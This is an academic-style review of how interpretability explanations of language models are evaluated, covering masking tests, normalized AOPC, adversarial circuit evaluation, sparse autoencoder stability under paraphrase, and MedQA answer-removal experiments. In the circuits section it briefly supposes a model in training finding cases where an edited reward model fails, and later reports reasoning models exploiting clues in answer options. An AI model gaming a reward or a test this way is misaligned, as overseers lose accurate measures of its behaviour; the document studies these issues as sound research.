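A second network of a different design chose the same label as the first for 81.3 percent of 150 SNLI hypotheses that had been reduced to fragments. We would expect much less agreement if the fragments worked only because of a quirk in the first network. Both networks were trained on a dataset in which single words predict the label, so a one-word hypothesis that makes no sense to a person may still contain the clue that both networks use.

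### Training models on masked text

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the usual complaint about odd-looking text is too weak. For a given trained model, replacing the words certainly caused the change in output, because the tester changed nothing else.

Their own argument is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose we train a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then score each word by how much the classifier's output changes when a mask token replaces it. The training data never contained the mask token, so the output for it depends largely on the network's random starting weights. If the classifier gives "awful" a 95 percent probability of being negative, the word scores 45 points when the mask token happens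 to get 50 percent, but only 5 points when it gets 90 percent.

Their remedy is to include masked text in training. Every batch contains a second copy of each example that keeps its label but only 5 to 50 percent of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points.

Retraining the model on inputs with words removed also made many explanations look worse. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing that set lowered a standard model's confidence by 55.8 points on average and a retrained model's by 31.6. They conclude that high scores are easier to obtain when the altered inputs are off-distribution. This probably explains part of the gap, but retraining may also change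 what the model relies on. A model that has to find the right label from a twentieth of the words learns to use whatever is left, so removing the words it relies on most should lower its confidence less.

Feng and colleagues also retrained their models, but with the opposite aim. They rewarded the models for being unsure about reduced inputs:

sum over ordinary examples of log *f*(*y* | *x*) + λ × sum over reduced examples of *H*

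where *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the correct answer and *H* is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The shortest version of the Tesla question that kept its answer became "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

Hase and colleagues train a model to keep its answer when words are missing, while Feng and colleagues train it to abandon that answer. Masking words would produce very different results for these two models, even if they classified ordinary text equally well and for the same reasons. Ordinary training data don't determine what a model should answer when half the words are missing, so a masking score depends partly on behavior that the task doesn't specify.

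The way a tester removes a word also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they used a mask token or stopped the model from attending to the removed tokens. Filling the gaps with a text generator, as Balkır and colleagues did, often left accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a text is, because a generator that replaces "awful" with "lovely" produces a natural sentence whose correct label has changed.

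### Comparing explanations of one model

Crothers and colleagues accept using masking scores to compare two explanations of the same model, since the model reacts to masked text in the same way for both. This covers the most common use of the scores, choosing between attribution methods. But a method could still win by finding words whose removal confuses the model. In Hase and colleagues' tests, the best of many random sets of words beat LIME, a widely used attribution method, on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

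Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, try to rescue comparisons between models as well. They study the area over the perturbation curve, which averages the fall in the output as words disappear in order of importance:

AOPC = (1/*N*) × sum over *i* of [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its top *i* words)]

Two tiny models show why the raw score misleads. Each model's output is the sum of the weights of the words present in a four-word input, and the four weights sum to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Ranking the words by weight explains each model perfectly, because the weights are the whole model. Removing the words one by one in that order lowers the first model's output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90.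 The second explanation scores higher only because its model concentrates its weight on fewer words.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the score:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

where the limits come from searching over the orders in which one could remove the words. Both perfect explanations now score 1. The method also copes with redundant words like "awful" and "terrible", because it compares a ranking with the best one available for that model and text.

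The limits vary a lot in practice. On the same short reviews, the highest possible score was typically around 0.8 for one BERT model and 0.3 for one RoBERTa model, so a score of 0.25 is poor for the first and close to the maximum for the second. Rescaling often changed which models scored best but rarely the ranking of attribution methods within a model, which supports the compromise that Crothers and colleagues accept.

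Some gaps between models remained after rescaling. On longer reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's computation fits the methods' assumptions less well. The models' reactions to off-distribution inputs could also contribute. The search for the highest possible score is a kind of attack, because it looks for the removals that most reduce the model's confidence. If a model reacts wildly to certain fragments, the search will find them and raise the score that an accurate explanation has to match.

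### Smaller changes to more natural inputs

Another way to answer the objection is to disturb the text less. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*. They left every word in place and searched for the smallest shift in the embeddings of the highlighted words that changed the prediction, much as Hsieh and colleagues had done.

They tested this on a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", for example, the program has to decide whether "with" belongs to "saw" or "cat". They compared its analysis of each sentence before and after changing the input. The similarity was between 0.79 and 0.82 when they removed important words and about 0.95 when they shifted embeddings. This gap is unsurprising because removing a word inevitably disrupts the structure around it, which is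 also the reason to avoid deletion in such a task.

The two tests rank explanation methods differently. For BERT on film reviews, LIME did best when Yin and colleagues removed words, while a method based on adversarial search did best when they shifted embeddings. This is partly because the tests measure different things. In a review that the model classifies as positive, removing "hate" may have no effect, but pushing its embedding towards something even more negative can flip the classification. Under the second test, "hate" therefore counts as important, although it is evidence against the model's classification.

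Smaller changes weaken the off-distribution objection but strengthen the objection that these tests measure robustness instead of reliance. The size of the smallest change that flips a prediction is a standard measure of robustness, and a separate argument would still be needed to connect it with reliance.

Yin and colleagues test explanation methods on sentences where a noun determines what "with" attaches to. Changing "telescope" to "tail" should attach "with" to "cat", so they treat the noun as a stand-in for the correct explanation and count how often each method ranks it highly. They write that a parser must rely on these nouns. But a parser could also guess from the verb or the preposition, in which case a method that ignored the noun would be right.

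### How attacked texts respond to masking

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, AAAI 2026) uses masking to detect attacks. The method masks up to 20 words of a text, one at a time, and measures the cosine distance between the average last-layer activation before and after each masking. Across 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model, the distance averaged 0.014 for ordinary texts and 0.028 for texts altered by an attacker. The average ratio of the altered texts' distance to the ordinary texts' was 1.93 with words chosen by gradient, but still 1.88 with words chosen at random.

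The result for random words supports the objection. If the model's reaction to masking mainly showed which words matter, masking random words should reveal much less than masking carefully chosen ones. Instead, the size of the reaction seems to depend on the whole text, perhaps because attacks leave the text close to the boundary between two classifications. If so, a large reaction to masking one word is weak evidence that the model relies on that word more than on others.

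Another part of the study supports the defenders. In an attacked text, the attacker's word changes together caused the wrong verdict, so we know something about the cause. Tuck and Verma found that when the attacker had changed one to six words in a review, the 20 words that the gradient ranked highest included over 80 percent of the changed words. Attributions can therefore locate words that affected the verdict. However, all three attack programs choose which words to change by estimating each word's importance to the model, so some of this agreement is built in.

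Crothers and colleagues had also found higher fidelity on most attacked texts. BERT's fidelity score on film reviews rose from 49.1 to between 69.0 and 87.9, probably because masking the altered words often restores the original prediction.

### Tests on generative models

Masking remains a standard test for newer models. *DMDIntel* (2026), for example, evaluates its attributions for large language models by masking the top-ranked tokens and measuring the fall in accuracy and confidence. It notes that masking the tokens chosen by gradient methods can cause large falls on hate speech, because these methods pick out explicit terms, even though they miss the context that matters.

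In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared BERT and RoBERTa with four generative models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed one word at a time to find the most important one, then altered the text and checked whether the most important word had changed. It changed in 47 percent of cases for the two older models and in 12.5 percent for the generative ones. The largest model had the lowest rate, at 8.3 percent.

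They warn that a stable explanation can still be misleading, and their own measure can produce one. When several words tie for the highest importance, it picks the leftmost. Suppose a model is so robust that removing any single word leaves its confidence unchanged. Every word then scores zero, so the measure picks the first word, and it picks the same word after almost any edit. The explanation would get a nearly perfect stability score even though it doesn't identify what the model relies on. It isn't clear how often this happened, but more robust models should produce more ties.

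Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, add a control that most earlier tests lacked, a comparison with random words. They keep the fifth of the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how often this preserves the model's score better than keeping an equally large random set. They either delete the other words or replace them with words from other texts. In one example, the explanation "gorgeous, seductive" beat random words 92 percent of the time with deletion and 68 percent with replacement.

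Across seven generative models and four tasks, explanations did worse than random words in 18 of 56 tests with deletion. Half of those 18 had success rates between 45 and 50 percent, close to chance, but some were much lower. The choice of test could reverse the result. For Llama 3.2 on a sentence-pair task, attributions based on attention beat random words 86.4 percent of the time with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. For Qwen on the same task, the figures were 77.3 and 77.5 percent. When the two tests agree like this, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one kind of damage. Their results fell on opposite sides of Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence in only 5 of 28 comparisons.

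The random control exposes the problem that Crothers and colleagues describe. Basu and Chakraborty also applied a standard score and their own to the written reasoning steps of ten large models. The two scores disagreed in 53 of 120 comparisons, and the standard score was more favourable in 49 of these. For one 70-billion-parameter model on a sentiment task, the standard score was 0.86 out of 1 because removing almost any step damaged the output, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 19 or 20 percent of the time.

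Large models can also fail to react when a tester removes the evidence. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment word has been removed, by falling back on what it learned in training. An unchanged prediction could therefore mean that the words never mattered, or that the model had used them and switched to another source once they were gone. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) faces the same problem with generated text, since models can write something plausible from memory after the sentences they had used are removed.

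Some researchers avoid damaged text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests 18 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on natural inputs that differ slightly from the original. A model's own explanation often helped to predict its answers to these inputs. It also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, so the benefit can't come only from the explanation sounding reasonable. But two natural inputs may differ in several ways, so it is harder to isolate the effect of one word with this test.

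Others train models on text with missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens throughout a text. Mask tokens are therefore common in its training, and the model treats them as an absence of information. Most current models write from left to right and have no such token. Even in the diffusion model, masking a word may not fully remove its information, because the model has learned to predict it from the other words.

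### A model with a planted dependence

Robustness and reliance are hard to separate in these studies because nobody knows in advance what the model relies on. Edin and colleagues' four-word models avoid this problem but are too simple to react strangely to masked text. Casper and colleagues planted faults in a real network, but most of the triggers never appear in normal photographs. A better test would plant a dependence that the model uses on every ordinary input.

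We could add a sentence to each of several thousand film reviews saying that the reviewer saw the film on a Monday or a Tuesday, chosen at random, and train a model to name the day. Nothing else in a review predicts the day, so a model that names it correctly for nearly all new reviews must rely on that word. We can confirm this by swapping the two days, which still leaves an ordinary review.

We would then train ten models from different starting weights, and ten more with masked copies of the reviews, as Hase and colleagues did. All twenty would rely completely on the day. Finally, we would mask the day and record how far each model's confidence falls, which is the score a perfect explanation would get.

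If masking measures reliance, the scores should be about the same for all twenty models. The sceptics would expect the first ten to differ widely, because the starting weights determine what each model does with a review that mentions no day. The second ten should all fall to about 50 percent confidence, because the masked reviews without a day were split evenly between the two labels. The Monday and Tuesday reviews need to be scored separately, because a model that answers "Monday" by default loses nothing on the first group and everything on the second, so its average looks normal. The losses don't average out this way for toxic comments, because one verdict is ten times as common as the other.

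Another set of models would learn to classify the sentiment of the same reviews, a task for which the day is irrelevant. Masking the day should not change their predictions, so any change would come from the masked text being unusual.

This design works because a single word determines the label. If each review also named a city that always matched the day, we could no longer tell from high accuracy which of the two words a model uses. We could find out only from reviews in which the day and city conflict, and those would be unlike anything the model had seen in training.

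## Whether worst-case failures count against an explanation

An explanation can fit a model on nearly every input and still fail on inputs that someone has searched for. For example, the explanation "It outputs 'negative' if it finds 'awful' or 'terrible'" correctly describes the small classifier on every ordinary review, but is wrong for any review that contains both "awful" and "zx". One could respond that the explanation was always incomplete, or that it was never meant to cover reviews containing "zx".

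In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defend the second response. They argue that an explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and must be wrong about some inputs. A critic who searches long enough can therefore refute any method with a counterexample. They consider this unproductive and would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or group of inputs. The argument doesn't cover every explanation, since adding "unless it finds 'zx'" makes the description of the small classifier exact, but it does apply to language models, because any readable description of one will leave a great deal out.

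In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) take the opposite view for circuits, arguing that we can't claim to understand a model if the circuit behaves differently from the full model on some of the task's own inputs. Averages are also little help when something is searching for failures. For example, if engineers edit a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training, the model being trained may find the cases where the edit fails. They acknowledge that this is speculation until people build safety measures on circuits.

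### Three circuits and a million pairs of inputs

They tested circuits that earlier studies had found for three tasks:

- Recipient: GPT-2 has to name the person who receives an object, as in the sentence about Mary and John.
- Docstring: a four-layer transformer without MLPs has to name the next parameter in the description of a Python function.
- Greater-than: GPT-2 has to complete "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with two digits above 94.

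Each circuit is a set of connections between components. Resample ablation, a form of patching, isolates the circuit by making every connection outside it carry values from another sentence, the corrupted input. The evaluation paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for all million pairs. If the model is almost certain of a token, a divergence of *D* means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about e⁻ᴰ, which is 37 percent for a divergence of 1 and 0.7 percent for 5.

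The original studies matched clean and corrupted inputs more closely. They kept the object and place the same in the recipient task and the event and century the same in the greater-than task, and they changed only parameter names in the docstring task. In their main test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso dropped these restrictions, but they restored them in a second test.

| Task | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
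|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Recipient | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With the original pairing, the recipient circuit does fairly well on average and very badly at worst. If the model is nearly certain of the name, a divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 0.015 percent. With free pairing, the mean divergence for the recipient task rises to 5.15, so the circuit fails on typical pairs rather than only on rare ones.

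uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing on the grounds that the original account of the recipient circuit mentions only names. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it and others copy the remaining one. If that is all that matters, then it shouldn't matter whether the rest of the model is processing a basketball or a drink. This is a fair test of the verbal account, and the account does badly. But the original study never claimed that the circuit would work with arbitrary values in the rest of the model. The results with the original pairing are therefore better evidence against the circuit itself, and the worst of them are still extreme for two of the three tasks.

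### Kisses, files and late years

The recipient circuit's worst failures often involve romantic objects. With the original pairing, seven of the ten worst prompts mention a kiss or a necklace. These are two of the dataset's eight objects, so we would expect two or three by chance. The circuit also did especially badly on both objects at the high percentiles of the million free pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones, but they haven't traced which parts.

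The ten worst free pairs fit this idea less well. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of the six use the same clean sentence. In all ten, the correct answer is a woman's name and the corrupted sentence contains only men's names, so gender may matter as much as romance. The circuit's top answer was "them" in eight of the ten. This answer probably came from the corrupted sentences, where a third person gives something to the other two and "them" would be a natural ending.

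Something similar happened in the docstring task. Seven of the ten worst free pairs used the same corrupted input, a function with parameters including "key", "file" and "filename". In all seven, the circuit answered "file", which wasn't a parameter of the clean function. With the original pairing, none of the ten worst cases showed this failure. In most of them, the circuit named the wrong parameter of the clean function.

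The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst free pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. These pairs combined a late year in the clean sentence, such as 1694, with a year ending in 01 in the corrupted one. For 1694, the clean sentence allows five endings (95 to 99), while the corrupted one allows 98. If the model spread its probability evenly over the five and the circuit over the 98, the divergence would be log(98/5), or about 3. This helps explain why these pairs are the worst, but it doesn't account for the full divergence of 5.31.

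### Failures that an average hides

An explanation can also fail on ordinary inputs that nobody has searched for. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits with GPT-2 separately on prompts GPT-2 answered correctly and prompts it got wrong. In the recipient task, with averages replacing the omitted activations, four circuits matched 97.3 to 99.5 percent of GPT-2's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors.

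The model makes few errors on this task, only 225 on the 26,000 prompts in one test set. At that rate, the circuit that researchers had found by hand would agree with the model about 98.8 percent of the time while failing to reproduce 85 percent of its errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit reproduced errors less often than correct answers that were equally close. The gap therefore remains even if many errors are near ties, which a small inaccuracy can reverse. Adding some of the omitted attention heads raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2 to 75.1 percent and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. So the circuit's failure to reproduce these errors showed that it had left out something about the model.

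A failure on one input is still a poor measure of how much of the model a circuit leaves out. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that agreement on a single input reveals little about whether a circuit and a model use similar algorithms. Suppose three components add 3, −3 and 1 to a model's score, for a total of 1. A circuit with only the third component matches the model's score exactly. Adding the first component includes more of the model but raises the circuit's score to 4. One large divergence refutes the claim that the circuit reproduces the model on all such inputs, but it doesn't show that a circuit with a smaller divergence is a more accurate explanation.

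Average scores can mislead too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes did the task worse, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, such circuits for the greater-than task scored on average 25.5 percentage points lower on new prompts than the alternatives.

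### Sparse features under paraphrase

Researchers often read a model's activations through a sparse autoencoder instead of studying its components directly. A related tool, the transcoder, takes an MLP's input and reproduces its output from a short list of active features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how far these features can change when someone rephrases a sentence. They used three levels of paraphrase:

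- Minor: a synonym replaces one content word.
- Medium: synonyms replace all the content words before a chosen target word.
- Major: a language model rephrases the sentence but keeps the target word.

They compared the 20 strongest features at the target word before and after the change by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists that share 15 features score 15/25, or 0.6, and two that share 8 score 8/32, or 0.25. The table gives the average over all layers.

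| Model | Tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
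| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer for GPT-2's autoencoder, the overlap was 0.27 for minor paraphrases and 0.05 (about two features out of 20) for major ones.

Ladner and Althoff obtained these figures by recording the activations for the different versions of a sentence, drawing the smallest box that contained them, and searching the box for the point where the features changed most. As with the boxes that La Malfa and colleagues drew around word embeddings, most points in such a box may not correspond to any sentence. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions at each position, so a box around just two versions can have 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two of them have to come from actual sentences. The table therefore shows how unstable the features could be near these sentences, and actual paraphrases may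 change them much less. Ladner and Althoff also chose target words with many meanings, which should make the features less stable than usual.

### What verification and retraining achieved

Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to bound the largest error that an autoencoder or transcoder can make in any single output value, anywhere in the box. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, they proved that this error was typically below 1, about as much as the model's own activations can vary within the box. The bounds were larger in later layers. They could be too loose there, but attacks also found larger errors, so the errors themselves do grow.

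They then retrained GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the whole range of errors possible in the box. This cut the proven bound by about 90 percent. But only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay in the list throughout the box. The true number may be higher, because the proof gives only a minimum.

The list of 20 is also a strange measure for the retrained autoencoder, which had an average of only 13.9 active features per sentence, compared with 74.4 before retraining. On average, at least six of the "strongest" 20 were therefore inactive, and losing one of those from the list wouldn't change how anyone reads the sentence.

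Stable features wouldn't be enough either. Ladner and Althoff point out that an autoencoder that activates the same features for every input would get a perfect overlap score but reveal nothing about the model.

### Whether the model or the explanation is at fault

Ladner and Althoff attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2, because the retrained autoencoder follows GPT-2 more closely and its features still change. GPT-2 changed its most likely next word on 21 percent of the minor paraphrases. If a synonym changes what the model computes, a faithful explanation should change too.

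The 21 percent is only partial support. The next word stayed the same on the other 79 percent, and a change of next word isn't always a sign of fragility, since several words may be almost equally good. The figure also comes from actual paraphrases, while the overlap scores come from searching the box. To connect the two results, researchers could run the rest of the model from each point that the search found. If the features change but the model's next-word probabilities don't, the autoencoder is more likely at fault. If both change, the new features may be accurate.

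In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to rule out a change in the model by requiring the predicted label to stay the same. They replaced words with close neighbours and kept the version whose attributions differed most from the original's. They tested LIME and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The table gives the rank correlation between old and new Integrated Gradients attributions on film reviews, with randomly chosen replacements for comparison.

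| Words changed | DistilBERT, search | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, search | RoBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Much of the change occurs even with random replacements, so the search accounts for only part of it. The model's output can also change substantially while its label stays the same. When "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", DistilBERT still classified it as negative, but its confidence fell from 98 to 57 percent. Its average confidence on film reviews fell from 97 to 82 percent after four replacements. RoBERTa's stayed at 98 percent, so its results are better evidence against the attribution method.

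A model can rely on different words even when its confidence stays the same. If we replace "terrible" with "dreadful" in the soup review, the meaning hardly changes and the small classifier still outputs "negative". But it doesn't recognise "dreadful", so its output now depends on "awful" alone. Deleting "awful" had no effect before, but now it flips the output. The complete change in attribution is therefore correct.

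Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this reply to Sinha and colleagues in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* and support it with an experiment. They built a two-part model for film reviews. The first part selects about a fifth of the words and the second sees only those words, so we know which words the verdict depends on directly. They then searched for altered reviews that kept the label but changed the selection. When the search could replace 10 percent of the words, it found a version that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8 percent of reviews, even with synonyms counted as the same word. At 20 percent, this rose to 50.5 percent.

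This proves that a model can change its evidence while keeping its label, but not that DistilBERT or RoBERTa did so. The reviews average about 19 words, so the model typically selects about four. A search can replace those four more easily than it can change everything an ordinary classifier uses.

Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models trained to resist attacks, because these should reason more consistently. Sinha and colleagues had already tested one such model, a version of BERT, and its attributions were less stable than those of the other models. When up to 10 percent of the words were changed, the correlation between its original and new attributions was 0.53. They didn't report results for an ordinary BERT, so the training may not be the cause, but the result gives little reason to expect that using such models will help.

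### Holding the model's computation fixed

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to determine whether unstable explanations come from the model or from the explanation method. They kept the input fixed and added noise to the model's output probabilities. The word rankings from LIME and two similar methods stayed the same, while noise in the input changed them. They conclude that the model is the main source of the instability.

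The result may come from how the noise was added. LIME compares the model's outputs on many copies of a text with different words missing. If every copy gets the same noise, all the probabilities shift and rescale together, so all the word scores are multiplied by the same factor and normally keep their order. If each copy gets its own noise, the largest amount tested, with a variance of 1 on numbers between 0 and 1, should have disrupted the rankings. It didn't, so the noise was probably shared, in which case the experiment is little evidence about LIME.

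LIME uses only the model's outputs on these altered copies of the text, which helps locate the source of the instability. Apart from chance in choosing the copies, its ranking can change only if the text or those outputs change. The model may treat two reviews alike but respond differently once words are removed, in which case the instability would be another effect of off-distribution inputs.

A better test would use a model whose reasons we know, such as the proposed one that names the day planted in each review. Testers could replace other words with synonyms and check that the model still names the day with the same confidence. If an attribution method then stops ranking the day first, it has made a mistake. Testers could also use Ju and colleagues' two-part model, keeping only the altered reviews for which it selects the same words as before.

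Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test for sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that small changes to the input could alter the autoencoder's features without notably affecting the model's activations. This points to a fault in the autoencoder more directly than Ladner and Althoff's results do.

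### Stating which inputs an explanation covers

Whether a failure counts against an explanation also depends on what the explanation was meant to cover. The prompts about kisses and necklaces were in the dataset for the recipient task, so defenders of the circuit can't dismiss them as out of scope. That defense could apply to prompts with unfamiliar objects, on which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect the circuit to do worse. A claim about a circuit also has to specify the replacement values, because the recipient circuit's average divergence was almost nine times as high with free pairing as with the original pairing. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds that researchers can get quite different circuits from equivalent sets of examples, which is a reason to specify the examples too.

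A claim about coverage can allow for some failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show how to bound a percentile by sampling. If we draw 59 pairs independently, the chance that all their divergences fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 percent. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the largest divergence in the sample is at least as high as the 95th percentile. Their million pairs reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs, so they cautiously count the pairs as only 1,000 independent draws when calculating this bound.

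Sampling can't rule out a failure above the chosen percentile. Ruling one out requires a proof, like the ones for sets of words. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides such proofs for image networks, with algorithms that find circuits guaranteed to agree with the full network across a continuous region of inputs or a range of replacement values.

A percentile is enough for someone who wants to know how a model usually completes such sentences. It gives much less assurance when the circuit is used to detect misuse, because an attacker can choose the prompt and needs only one that the circuit gets wrong.

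## Whether an edit that changes a behaviour identifies its cause

Researchers can test explanations of a model's behaviour by editing its prompt. If they think a model doesn't follow its instructions because they are unclear, they can clarify the instructions and see whether the model follows them. The edited prompt is still ordinary text, so this method avoids most of the problems that masking causes. But even a short edit usually changes several things, any of which could have caused the result.

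### Exam questions without the right answer

Language models score highly on MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions. They may reason their way to the answers or pick options that match patterns in their training data. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to find out which. They took 100 questions, replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers" and had a clinician check whether this was now the right choice. The clinician confirmed that it was for 68 questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68.

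Bedi and colleagues predicted that a model that reasons would do equally well on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. They took a fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching.

| Model | Original, correct out of 68 | Edited, correct out of 68 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 58 to 63 | 33 to 42 | 26 to 37 |
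| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

The table groups three models because the paper's text and its own table disagree about which model got which score. The drops in score for these three models and Llama are far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for DeepSeek-R1 is weaker. If it lost six questions and gained none, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 percent of the time, or about 7 percent if it lost seven and gained one.

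These results show that a high MedQA score doesn't reflect a skill that works equally well however the options are presented. They are much weaker evidence of pattern matching, because the edited questions may simply be harder. A model only has to find the best option in the original version, but in the edited version it has to decide that every remaining option is wrong. Doctors might also do worse on the edited questions, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test any doctors.

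Some models also seem reluctant to choose "none of the above". In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification*, this was the correct answer for some bladder images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o chose it for only 9.5 to 27.3 percent of those images, and o3 initially chose it for 45.5 percent. Nobody had removed a familiar answer from this task, so that can't explain the low rates. The models may also have misread the images.

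Removing the correct option also takes away information. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 sets of questions. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do much better than they did without options, because they exploited information in the options. Such a model loses a useful clue when the correct option is gone, even if it has never seen the question.

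A good score on the edited questions doesn't rule out memorisation either. In one of Bedi and colleagues' examples, the original answer was "Reassurance". A model that had memorised this answer could choose "None of the other answers" because "Reassurance" was missing, without any medical reasoning.

### Controls for the medical questions

A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. In terms of odds,

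new odds = old odds × *p*(result | hypothesis 1) / *p*(result | hypothesis 2)

Suppose accuracy is 90 percent likely to fall if models match familiar answers and 80 percent likely to fall if the edited questions are just harder. A fall then multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by only about 1.1. Bedi and colleagues predicted a fall, but the second explanation predicts one too.

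*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a better design, which makes two separate edits to a mathematics problem. One slightly changes the problem's meaning, and the other only paraphrases it. A model that has memorised the answer should keep it even when the meaning changes, and may fail on the paraphrase, whereas a model that reasons should change its answer for the new meaning and keep it for the paraphrase.

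Something similar would work for the medical questions. The table gives two possible controls and what each hypothesis predicts.

| Control | If models match familiar answers | If the "none" option is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the correct option but keep it in the list | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Put the "none" option into new, unpublished questions | Accuracy falls less than on published questions | Accuracy falls about as much |

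Both hypotheses may be partly true, in which case the controls would help estimate how much each contributes. The second control also needs new questions as difficult as the old ones.

Newer medical tests include only some of these controls. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* also replaces the correct MedQA option with a negative one, such as "none of the options are correct", but uses only questions the model has already answered correctly. This is meant to exclude questions that the model fails for lack of medical knowledge, but it keeps those the model guessed correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It will get about 85 right, five of them by luck. If it guesses again on those five, it will get about four wrong, even if the questions are unedited. Running the unedited questions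 twice would measure this drop.

Before making any other change, the test also adds an instruction that more than one option may be correct. A model could fail because of that instruction rather than the missing answer, so the test needs a version with only the new instruction.

*From Small to Large* (2026) looks for memorisation by checking which medical questions each of twelve models can reconstruct, then comparing accuracy on those questions with accuracy on the others. This method does not use a "none" option. The models did better on the questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 percentage points with multiple-choice options and 14.5 points without them.

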